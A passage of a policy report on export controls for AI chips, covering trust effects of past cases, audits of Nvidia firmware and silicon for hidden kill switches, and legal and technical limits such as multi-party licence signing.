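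Huawei's accounts suggest that losing suppliers hurt it much more than losing trust. In 2021 its revenue from telecom operators fell by 7%, while revenue from its consumer business, mainly phones, fell by half. US export controls had cut off the advanced chips its phones needed, and it had sold its budget phone brand, Honor. The comparison is imperfect because many of those operators are in China and would never have excluded Huawei. Even so, a government can apparently hurt a foreign company more by blocking its supplies than by warning its customers.

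### Forecasts after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting data from American internet companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, soon forecast that American cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years as foreign customers left. The low figure was based on losing about 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and the high figure on losing 20%. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016 if it spread to American customers and other kinds of IT services.

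Some losses appeared quickly. Cisco reported in November 2013 that its orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, although weak economies there also reduced orders. That December, Brazil chose a Swedish fighter jet over Boeing's. A government source told Reuters that the spying had ruined the American bid, though the Swedish jet was also cheaper. Reuters also found that China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, while the number of approved Chinese products grew.

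But the American cloud industry did not shrink. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. In Europe, where public anger was strong, local providers' share of the cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Forrester lowered its forecast in 2015. ITIF said that year that the damage would probably far exceed $35 billion, but offered no new measurement.

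The forecasts may still have been right, because American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks, and nobody can observe those missing sales. But the losses were concentrated where a government could direct purchases and wanted to support local suppliers. Most private customers stayed with the American companies, whose services were cheaper or better. China's purchases of Nvidia chips have followed much the same pattern.

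### Buyers in Europe, the Gulf and India

European politicians often talk about depending less on American technology, and the loss of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email account gave them an example of the risk. The European Commission has invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres costing €30 billion in total. About €1 billion of the public money is committed, which Stan compares with a single day of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The centres would also need chips, and no European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's best GPUs. The French company Mistral, which presents itself as Europe's independent alternative to American AI companies, announced in 2025 that it would build its own computing service with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

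These purchases are reasonable, because a European company that owns its GPUs is less exposed to a dispute with Washington than one that rents an American cloud service. If operating licences removed that advantage, European buyers might react much more strongly than they have reacted to ordinary dependence on Nvidia.

Gulf buyers have gone furthest in accepting American conditions to get chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove its Huawei equipment to reassure Washington.

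In India, Microsoft's suspension of Nayara's accounts strengthened calls for domestic technology, and the government has moved official email to Zoho, an Indian company. Chips are harder to replace. India's IT minister said in January 2025 that the country would have its own GPU in three to five years. By late 2025, the government's AI programme had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips, nearly all of them American-designed.

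### Southeast Asia and the location requirement

For customers in Southeast Asia, getting Nvidia's chips has been a bigger problem than deciding whether to trust them. In July 2026 Nvidia more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Constantin's *Nvidia builds a white list* (2026). In November, after the new US rule, it reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, 2026).

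The Malaysian government complained publicly that it had too little information. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for those names because Malaysia lacked proper records and was struggling to enforce the American rules. A location service that reported only to Nvidia and Washington would not give Malaysia the information it lacked. Malaysia might be more willing to support one that also showed its own officials which chips were in the country.

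Nvidia's location requirement for neoclouds outside the United States was only days old at the start of December, so there are still few reactions to it. Richard Rudometkin, an American reseller, told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help win approvals in Malaysia, "by all means, we're going to do it". But the data sent to Nvidia would come from his customers.

A simple calculation shows why those customers might agree. Suppose that a neocloud is waiting for 10,000 GPUs that it could rent out for $2 an hour each:

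revenue lost in a 30-day delay = 10,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $14.4 million

Few neoclouds would give up that much to keep their temperature and activity data private, especially if a competitor had already agreed to share its own.

Refusing is also difficult because the obvious alternatives are limited. The Chip Security Act would cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a buyer could not avoid the mandate by switching to another American supplier. Huawei has strong demand at home, and the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend AI chips could break US export rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

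### Lost trust or reopened markets

Nvidia expects mandated kill switches to damage trust in American technology, and the chip industry's trade group fears that compulsory location checks would do the same. Supporters of location verification expect the opposite, because a buyer that can prove where its chips are should be safer for Washington to approve. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different features and partly different markets.

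A location check would have little effect on chip sales in China. Beijing already limits purchases for its own reasons, and the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Proof that a chip was in China would not help sell it there, because the US government wants to keep it out of the country.

Elsewhere the case for verified location is stronger. The Gulf approvals show that the US government will allow large sales when buyers accept oversight, although those deals also involved diplomacy and investment, so nobody can tell how much the reporting terms contributed. In Southeast Asia, a location check would address the fear that someone might send chips on to China, but not the other half of the new rule, which concerns Chinese companies' remote use of chips. As of early December, no public report showed that joining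 Fleet Intelligence had helped any customer get a licence faster. Washington could make joining much more attractive by promising faster licences to customers who do.

Nvidia's warning is more convincing about off switches. No earlier case closely matches them, since the Snowden leaks concerned spying and the bans on Micron and Huawei stopped new purchases without disabling old equipment. A buyer planning a multibillion-dollar data centre would have to consider that its chips might stop working during a dispute, and a government could justify paying for slower local chips as insurance. The lost sales would take years to show because owners keep GPUs for several years and currently have few alternatives. Many would accept the switch at first and reconsider when they next replaced their chips. By then, Huawei or another supplier might have a competitive product.

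## What independent audits can and cannot show

A buyer who distrusts Nvidia but has no good substitute for its chips can ask for an independent audit. To rule out a hidden switch, an auditor would have to answer five questions:

1. Is the source code complete? Source code is the form of a program that people write and can read. An auditor cannot find a hidden function in a file that the maker has held back.
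2. Does the code contain an unwanted function? Someone has to read it, or search it with tools, and work out what each part does.
3. Does this code produce the firmware that is actually installed? The maker could show auditors one version and ship another.
4. Does the chip match its design? A circuit that someone added in the factory would appear in no source code.
5. Will the next update preserve the result? New firmware can add a function that the old firmware lacked.

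A gap at any point in an audit can make the rest of the work worthless. For example, if auditors read every line of a program but the data centre runs a different one, they still don't know what the data centre's software does.

### Matching source code to firmware

A compiler turns source code into machine code that a chip can run, and the maker packages the machine code as a firmware file. Engineers call this process a build, and someone can tamper with it while leaving the source code clean. Russian intelligence officers did this to SolarWinds, an American software company, in 2020. When a build started, their malware swapped in an altered file, then put the original back afterwards. About 18,000 customers installed the resulting updates.

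Reproducible builds guard against such tampering by letting others recreate identical firmware from the source code. The check has four steps:

1. The maker hands over the source code, the exact version of the compiler and all the settings it used.
2. The auditor builds the firmware on a separate computer.
3. The auditor strips the signature from the maker's released file, because nobody can recreate it without the signing key.
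4. The auditor computes a hash of each file. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

Many builds fail this test even though no one has tampered with them. For example, a compiler may write the date or a folder name into the file, so two builds of the same source code can differ. Auditors sometimes settle for binary equivalence, which allows differences as long as someone can explain them.

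Matching files can still contain a backdoor. The intruders at Juniper altered the source code, so an auditor's build would have matched the official release. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. If the maker and the auditor both used such a compiler, their files would match and both would contain the backdoor.

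### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) made the best-documented attempt to audit distrusted equipment. It opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 to examine the Huawei equipment in British phone and broadband networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how the centre worked.

Huawei owned the centre and agreed its yearly budget. This created a conflict of interest, which the British government tried to offset. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, had the right to decide which products the centre examined. GCHQ led the appointment of the centre's senior managers, and permanent staff had to pass the same vetting as British intelligence officers. The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy,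 and GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. In its audit for 2020, it found that a letter giving the centre's director authority over money and hiring had lapsed that December, and that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The board concluded that neither problem had harmed the centre's work.

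The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 two years later. Recruiting was hard because candidates needed rare technical skills and a security clearance that typically took six months. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it did.

The centre took more than six years to get Huawei's complete source code. In 2011 it first tried to match code to installed software and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

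Even then, the centre could rarely recreate Huawei's software. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) blamed the company's build process. Build computers held leftovers from earlier builds, and some compilers were out of date and gave inconsistent results. Components with the same version number contained different code. By the end of 2018 the centre had matched only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could use that version in its network. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* warned that Huawei could have shown the reviewers clean code and installed something else, though nobody has shown that it did.

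The centre verified eight builds in 2019. But each match took a special project and was not a normal result of Huawei's build process, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. Findings for one customer also did not automatically apply to another, so the centre had to examine all five versions of Huawei's 5G base station that Britain's four operators were running that year.

| Year examined | Product evaluations | Source code matched to installed software | Conclusion |
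|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39 | One product, in a version no operator could use | "Limited assurance" and no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds, as a special project | Limited assurance, despite some improvements |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds, as expected | No overall improvement in quality, but better assurance expected under a new law |

### Poor engineering or a backdoor

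The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic flaws, such as default passwords and programming errors that could let an outsider crash the equipment. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference".

This finding did not show that the equipment was secure. An attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. The NCSC also judged only the defects that the centre had found, so the equipment could still have contained a backdoor that the centre had missed.

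Code shows what a program does, but often not why someone wrote it that way. While fixing serious flaws in its broadband equipment, Huawei added a command that switched off some of the product's protections. The NCSC attributed the command, which could look like a backdoor, to poor repair procedures and "a complete lack of security awareness". That is probably right, since Huawei knew that the centre would examine the code. But deliberate weaknesses can be designed to look like mistakes, as those in Crypto AG's machines were.

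Some flaws are better evidence of intent than others. Carelessness is unlikely to produce a weakness like the one in Dual EC, which only the holder of a secret number can exploit. Software is also suspicious if it hides from the owner's tools or checks for a condition with no engineering purpose, such as the workshop coordinates in the Polish trains. An operator has to fix a serious flaw whatever its origin, but a government needs evidence of intent before it accuses a foreign state of sabotage.

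An audit of Nvidia's firmware would almost certainly find flaws, because software of that size always has some. China's regulator asked about vulnerabilities and backdoors together, so it could have presented ordinary flaws as proof of its suspicions.

### Transparency centres and SAFE reviews

Some companies invite outsiders to inspect their code. *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* (Meyer, 2017) reported that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky promised an independent review of its source code in October 2017, after the US government had banned federal agencies from using its products. Kaspersky now lets government experts and business customers read its code and updates at transparency centres. They can also rebuild the software and compare it with the public version, which HCSEC took years to do for even one Huawei product. But visitors rely on Kaspersky's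 experts for help, and a visiting team is unlikely to learn as much as HCSEC's permanent staff of 39.

Microsoft has let governments inspect Windows source code since 2003. It opened its first transparency centre in 2014 and later opened one in Beijing. The programme is for governments, so ordinary business customers have to rely on what officials conclude. Access did not guarantee sales, as China joined the programme in 2003 but barred Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014.

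Kaspersky's *Protection beyond detection* reports that only three of 14 security vendors in a comparison had transparency centres for reviewing source code, and one of those was for government customers only. It ranks Kaspersky's own centres as the broadest, but the company has an obvious interest in that ranking.

In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, launched a review programme called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A device's maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list, according to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. The reviewer starts with a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device and how, and then examines the firmware. The maker receives a confidential full report, and the reviewer signs a short one for publication, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity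 Services* (2026), a brochure from one of the approved reviewers. The short report format includes a hash of the firmware, so an owner can check whether the installed version is the one the reviewer examined.

SAFE has two practical advantages over a transparency centre. Any buyer can read the short report without travelling, and makers can return for smaller reviews when their firmware changes. The full reports can be long. Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to review Caliptra, a design for the security block inside data-centre chips, and the public report is 71 pages.

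The assurance is still modest. NCC Group explains that a short report assures the reader only that someone carried out a review in a standard way. Until January 2026 the programme also lacked security requirements specific to each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. The threat model matters to a buyer who fears a kill switch, because if it treats the maker as trustworthy, the reviewer has no reason to look for one that the maker installed.

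### Which Nvidia code is open

Nvidia has opened some of the code that runs on the owner's server, but not the firmware that runs on the GPU.

| Part | Is the source open in 2026? | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules, the part of the driver inside the operating system | Yes, for Linux | Read, build and install them |
| The driver's other libraries, including those for CUDA | Mostly not | Observe their behaviour |
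| GPU firmware | No | Check that the file is Nvidia's |
| Fleet Intelligence agent | Yes | Read and build it, and watch what it sends |
| Nvidia's monitoring and attestation servers | No | See only what the servers return |
| Chip design | No | Examine a chip under a microscope |

Nvidia first published the source code of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022 and now releases it with every new driver. According to Nvidia's driver documentation, confidential computing works only with these open modules, so customers with the greatest need for secrecy can at least read that part of the driver.

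Nvidia opened its GPU driver but kept some of the code that runs its GPUs in closed firmware. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that this firmware can take over start-up and management tasks from the driver. In *Open Source?*, cypherpunks2 (2025), a pseudonymous reader of the Linux news site LWN, argues that moving this work into closed firmware let Nvidia open the driver without revealing how its GPUs work. The comment is weak evidence of Nvidia's motive, but it fits the division of work in the manual. The closed firmware is also large, with files for three generations of consumer cards totaling 62 MB, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

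Nvidia may not open-source much more of its driver. In a thread on its developer forum, *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, someone who appears to be an Nvidia employee wrote that they were "not aware of any plans" to publish the rest.

The Fleet Intelligence agent is much easier to audit. NVIDIA (2026) publishes it under a licence that lets anyone read, change and rebuild the code, so an auditor could find out whether the agent contains a command to stop a GPU.

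Attestation could connect an audit to the chips in a particular building. If auditors rebuilt the firmware and published their own measurements of it, owners could check their GPUs' measurements against the auditors' instead of Nvidia's. Owners would still have to trust that the chip's circuits measure the firmware correctly.

### Searching a chip for altered circuits

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested whether a microscope could reveal tampering by a chip factory. They had four chips and the original design files for each. Since they could not alter finished chips, one team made ten small changes to each design file, so that the real chip no longer matched it. The changes simulated a factory adding logic cells, the small blocks that make up a chip, or replacing one kind of cell with another.

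A second team then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. They ground and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer and took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design and compared the two cell by cell. The table combines the figures for added and replaced cells from a presentation by Puschner and colleagues. Chip generations with smaller numbers are newer and have finer features.

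| Chip generation | Cells | Planted changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that a clean room, a specialised microscope and better software would improve the results.

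These results are reassuring for anyone worried about a dishonest factory, partly because a useful kill switch would probably need more than one altered cell. If ten cells were altered and a search had only an independent 50% chance of finding each one, it would miss all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

Scaling the method up to an AI chip would be a big job. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, while the searched area of the 28 nm chip was 0.962. At the same speed per square millimetre, one microscope would need:

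imaging time = 814 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 30,500 hours ≈ 3.5 years

A government could afford twenty microscopes, which could finish in about two months. But the H100's features are several times finer, so the pictures would have to be sharper and would take longer. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, people would also have to check about 245,000 alarms for a chip with a billion cells.

The search destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. One chip might be enough to find a circuit present in every unit. But if someone had altered 1% of the chips in a large shipment, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 of them for a 95% chance of including an altered one.

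The method also works only if the auditor can trust the design file. If a US agency had persuaded Nvidia to design a kill switch into a chip, the switch would appear in both the file and the silicon, and even a perfect search would find no difference. To find the switch, an auditor would have to work out what the circuits do, which is much harder than comparing pictures. The study therefore addresses tampering by Nvidia's contract manufacturer better than the fear that Nvidia itself might cooperate with Washington.

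### What an audit could have settled about the H20

China's regulator asked Nvidia for supporting materials, but a full audit would have required the firmware's source code, the means to rebuild it and the chip design. With the source code and a build that matched the firmware on the chips, auditors could have looked for the location and authorisation checks that Chinese state media described. They could also have run some H20 chips offline for months, with the server's clock set to various future dates. That might have exposed a shut-off set for a later date or a licence that needed renewal.

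Testing alone cannot rule out a secret trigger. If a hidden function needed a 64-bit number to activate it, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to get through all 2^64 possibilities. An auditor would have to find the function by reading the code or tracing the circuits.

China could have done some of this work without Nvidia's help. If the H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, as many analysts believe, a laboratory could have compared the two under a microscope. The comparison would reveal a circuit that Nvidia had added only to the H20, but not one present in both chips.

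The choice of auditor would have mattered as much as the method. Beijing would have had little reason to believe an American firm hired by Nvidia. British officials could rely on HCSEC because their own government vetted its staff and had the final say. A Chinese equivalent would let engineers approved by Beijing read Nvidia's code in a building that Nvidia owned. Nvidia would worry about its designs reaching Huawei, and it would probably need a US export licence to show them.

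Such a centre would also give the Chinese government early knowledge of flaws in chips that the rest of the world uses. HCSEC normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. In 2019, however, it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant vulnerability so that Britain could protect itself first. A Chinese centre that similarly delayed giving Nvidia details could leave the company's other customers exposed to a flaw that Chinese intelligence agencies knew about.

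A laboratory in a third country would be easier for both governments to accept, especially if Chinese engineers and outside experts each rebuilt the firmware on their own computers. But Beijing would also have to want an audit, and officials who wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips had little reason to seek one, because a clean result would have removed Beijing's stated reason for distrusting the H20.

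### Why an audit cannot bind a government

An audit covers a product as it was when the auditors examined it. Nvidia could sign different firmware the next day, by choice or because a government compelled it. Buyers could delay every update until auditors checked it, but the wait could be long. HCSEC, with its permanent staff and government backing, aimed to examine each product only once every two years.

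The centre's history shows how a government can disrupt an audit from outside. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the company began replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more hardware analysis to be as confident in the altered products. When Britain decided in 2020 to phase out Huawei's 5G equipment, the centre had not announced finding a backdoor. The decision came after Washington had tightened its rules further, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some products.

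Despite Kaspersky's openness, the US Commerce Department banned the sale of its software to American customers in June 2024 and later banned updates. The department reasoned that the Russian government could influence or direct the company, and that only a ban would remove the risk. Inspecting the existing code could not rule out future influence, and a Chinese regulator could make the same argument about Nvidia and the US government.

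Audits would help least with chips that need a renewable operating licence. Even if auditors confirmed that the licensing system worked as described, the issuing state could refuse the next renewal, and the chips would stop working without any change to the firmware the auditors had approved.

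## Limits on chip controls that answer the fears

An auditor can confirm how a chip control works but cannot stop a government from using it. Designers and lawmakers could limit what the control can do, what it reveals and who must agree before anyone uses it. Few of these limits help with all four feared powers: locating a chip, disabling it, reading its data, and threatening to do any of these as leverage.

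### Reports that cannot stop a chip

The mildest kind of control only reports information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing a small security processor into a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. In the reporting-only version, the processor could prove facts about the chip, such as its rough location, but could not block any work. The paper argues that such chips "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have".

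That is true of the chip itself, but the reports would make existing powers easier to use. A government that knows which company's data centre failed a check can refuse that company's next export licence instead of restricting a whole region. An honest Malaysian company might welcome this, but a company caught in a political dispute with Washington would not.

A later firmware update could also give a reporting-only chip an off switch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a safeguard called a ratchet. If nothing forces owners to update, they can accept only the versions that give them more freedom, so the rules can loosen but not tighten. Nvidia's GPUs already work roughly this way, but owners can leave security holes unpatched.

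### Less data in fewer hands

If each chip reports only whether it is in an allowed area, the owner could combine the answers and tell the export-control agency that, for example, 9,998 of 10,000 chips had passed. The agency would learn that the owner needed to account for two chips, but not where the others were.

Chips could also accept landmarks run by several governments, and they could send their pings anonymously so that a landmark's operator could not ignore one company's chips. But a government could defeat the anonymity by answering only chips that identified themselves.

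Not collecting detailed records is safer than trying to control who sees them. The owner could keep the records and let an inspector read them on site and take away only a conclusion, but the US government could still demand copies as a condition of the next sale. A neutral record-keeper might be more convenient, but it would have to be beyond the reach of both sides' courts and spies. Being based in a neutral country would not guarantee that, since the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company.

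None of this would stop someone from reading a customer's models or training data through altered firmware.

### A guaranteed minimum after a licence expires

A grace period protects an owner from a short breakdown at the licensing office, but only delays the effect of a deliberate refusal. Aarne and Petrie suggest a more lasting protection, which they compare to a bill of rights. When a chip's permission expired, it would enter a basic mode in which small groups of chips could run any program and larger groups could run AI models that the authorities had permanently approved.

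The basic mode, like a rule that requires licences only for large computations, would protect ordinary users much better than the AI developers a government might most want to pressure. It would also be hard to build, because if the permanent rules contained a mistake, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

Petrie proposes simpler precautions for operating licences. Different batches of chips could use different licence keys, so that one stolen key would not work everywhere. Satellite links could carry renewals if the normal connection failed. These precautions would help against thieves and accidents, but not against an issuer that refuses to renew.

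### Three of five signatures

With multi-party approval, a chip obeys an order only if several key holders have signed it. Suppose that the United States, the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil each hold a key, and that any three signatures are enough. A licence renewal would work as follows:

1. The owner sends the chip's request to all five key holders.
2. Each holder decides separately whether to sign the licence with its own key.
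3. The owner passes the licence to the chip, which checks the signatures against five public keys stored inside it.
4. The chip accepts the licence if at least three signatures are valid.

No state could then issue a shutdown command or a licence by itself. Thieves would also need three keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, so if each key had an independent 1% chance of theft in a year:

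chance of losing at least three keys ≈ 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001%

That is a risk of one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The risk would be much higher if all five offices used the same flawed software.

Expiring licences create a different danger, because key holders can stop a chip by refusing to sign:

refusals needed to block a renewal = key holders − signatures required + 1

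If renewal requires signatures from three of five states, blocking it takes 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 states. One or two hostile states could not stop the chips, but three acting together could. If the rule required four signatures, two states could block every renewal.

| Signatures required out of five | Fewest states that can issue an order | Fewest states that can block a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
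| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures protects chip owners from harmful orders, but it also means that fewer refusals can block a licence renewal. Designers could therefore require many signatures for a new restriction and only one for a renewal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states might be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

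That would protect owners well but ruin the licence as an export control. If China held one of the keys, it could license every chip that smugglers brought into the country. If China held none, Chinese buyers would have little reason to trust the system. No rule about signatures can settle the disagreement between the United States and China over who should have the chips.

Multi-party approval would also have to cover firmware. Nvidia alone signs its GPUs' firmware today, so the US could order the company to issue an update that accepted one signature instead of three. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, every major state or bloc in the agreement would have to sign each update. Each version would last perhaps three months, after which the chip would lock.

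If every state had to sign the next version of the rules, one state could lock every chip by refusing. Letting a majority extend the current version could prevent this, but in an agreement with only three members, two could still threaten the third. If an extension needed only one or two signatures, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Signing devices that number everything they sign might prevent this, but researchers have not worked out the details.

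### Limits in law and contracts

Most of the legal protections a chip owner might want are only suggestions. The table compares them with the U.S. House's June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which Congress could still change.

| Protection | What the June text contains |
|---|---|
| Ban on remote disabling | No ban, only a statement that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |
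| Notice to the owner | None, though any rule on reporting failed checks must allow for reasonable repair time |
| Appeal | No new right of appeal |
| Public reporting | Reports to Congress, which may have secret annexes |
| Expiry date | None for the main requirement |
| Compensation or guaranteed support | None |

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft Act as prohibiting features that could disable chips "without due process". Neither the June text nor the original U.S. Senate bill contains such a rule.

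A ban on remote disabling would be the most useful of these protections, but it would have to cover more than shutdown commands. It would also have to cover refusals to renew a licence, deliberate slowing of chips, and export bans that stopped a company from sending renewals.

An appeal would help only if the chips kept running while it was pending. The June text adopts the procedures of the 2018 export-control law, which exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. An owner would mainly have to appeal to the Commerce Department, which might have made the original decision.

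Having to compensate owners for mistakes would give the issuer a reason to avoid them. But people can generally sue the US government for money only where Congress has allowed it. A foreign owner could more easily claim from a fund that the issuer had paid into beforehand, with an independent arbitrator in another country. A government that badly wanted to stop the chips might still do so and pay the compensation.

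Contracts can offer some protection without a new law. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also planned to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. A chipmaker could promise to contest shutdown orders and leave spare parts with a local partner. But the chipmaker would still have to obey an order if it lost in court, and the local partner could not sign new firmware without the chipmaker's key.

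### Open design and shared control

According to the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, rival states could accept a control that none of them owned. The design would be public, and experts from each side would have to justify every choice in it. An unexplained constant like the one in Juniper's firewalls would therefore attract questions before anyone built a chip.

If the rivals still distrusted each other, each bloc could make its own security processor to the same specification. Every order would pass through both, and the device would lock if their answers differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this duplication raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. A third country could trust the device as long as it believed the two blocs were not secretly cooperating. However, either bloc might be able to lock the device by making its processor give a wrong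 answer.

Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

For 100 altered devices, it would be only about 10%. They would therefore also assign devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not send the altered ones to a chosen buyer.

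Shared control is the best answer in principle to the fear of one government holding the switch, but it would take years to develop. It also depends on major states coming to see advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear technology. Without that belief, Washington has little reason to share control of chips it can already refuse to sell.

### Whether a mandate would stay narrow

Critics can reply that a government could widen any mandated mechanism later. Both the U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 and the June text provide for adding stronger mechanisms. Rehman, who supports the Act, already wants its optional record of chip locations made compulsory, partly because the record could help verify a future AI treaty. Foster's planned bill on operating licences would go further.

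The flexible-guarantee researchers describe expansion as a path to success. Companies would first adopt the technology for security, governments would then require it for some exports, and an international agreement would later extend it to most large data centres. The researchers want a mechanism that can adapt to new dangers, but that flexibility would also make it easier to misuse.

Supporters can correctly say that the Chip Security Act became narrower between 2025 and 2026, and that Congress could order an off switch even if it had never required location checks. But a location mandate would make an off switch easier to add. The landmark servers, the chip register and the code that answers pings would already exist, and new firmware would only have to stop the chip when it got no valid reply. Inspections could also become more intrusive, but they leave nothing in the chip that an update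 could turn into an off switch.

A promise not to widen the mandate would be credible only if the US government could not break it alone. An ordinary law would not be enough, because a later Congress could change it. An expiry date would force lawmakers to vote again, but they could use that vote to widen the mandate. Section 702, the foreign-surveillance law, had an expiry date, and Congress widened the law when renewing it in 2024.

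A technical limit on which rules can be added later would be stronger. The original idea for flexible guarantees included permanent rules against adding a backdoor or forcing chips to report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably infeasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one. The paper also expresses doubt that governments would bind themselves in this way.

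Two simpler arrangements could work sooner. The owner could keep the right to refuse updates, provided the chip needed no licence to keep running. Or the chip could accept new firmware only if both Nvidia and a body the buyer trusted had signed it. That body could block a new off switch, but it could also delay an urgent security fix.

Even a credible promise about chips would leave buyers dependent on American supplies and support. According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of concerns that the US could control them through their software. CSIS recommends an independent technical review by NIST before any chip mandate, and easier access to chips for companies that volunteer for checks. Voluntary checks would give buyers more choice, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was also voluntary until November 2026.

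### What each limit leaves unsolved

The table shows whether each limit would reduce each of the four powers, assuming that everyone followed it.

| Limit | Locating | Disabling | Reading data | Leverage | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | No | Yes | No | Partly | New firmware could add an off switch |
| Yes-or-no location reports | Partly | No | No | No | A government could demand more detail |
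| Records held by the owner or a neutral party | Partly | No | Partly | No | Governments could demand or steal them |
| Grace period or basic mode | No | Partly | No | Partly | Long disputes would still stop large training runs |
| Right to refuse updates | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Security holes could stay open, and licences could still expire |
| Three-of-five approval, including firmware | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Three allies could act together |
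| Legal ban on remote disabling | No | Partly | No | Partly | Congress could repeal it |
| Notice and appeal | No | Partly | No | Partly | Chips might stop before a decision |
| Public reporting | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Secret orders could stay secret |
| Expiry date for the mandate | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Congress could renew and widen it |
| Compensation or guaranteed support | No | Partly | No | Partly | A government might accept the cost |
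| Open design with shared control | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nobody has built it, and rivals might not agree |
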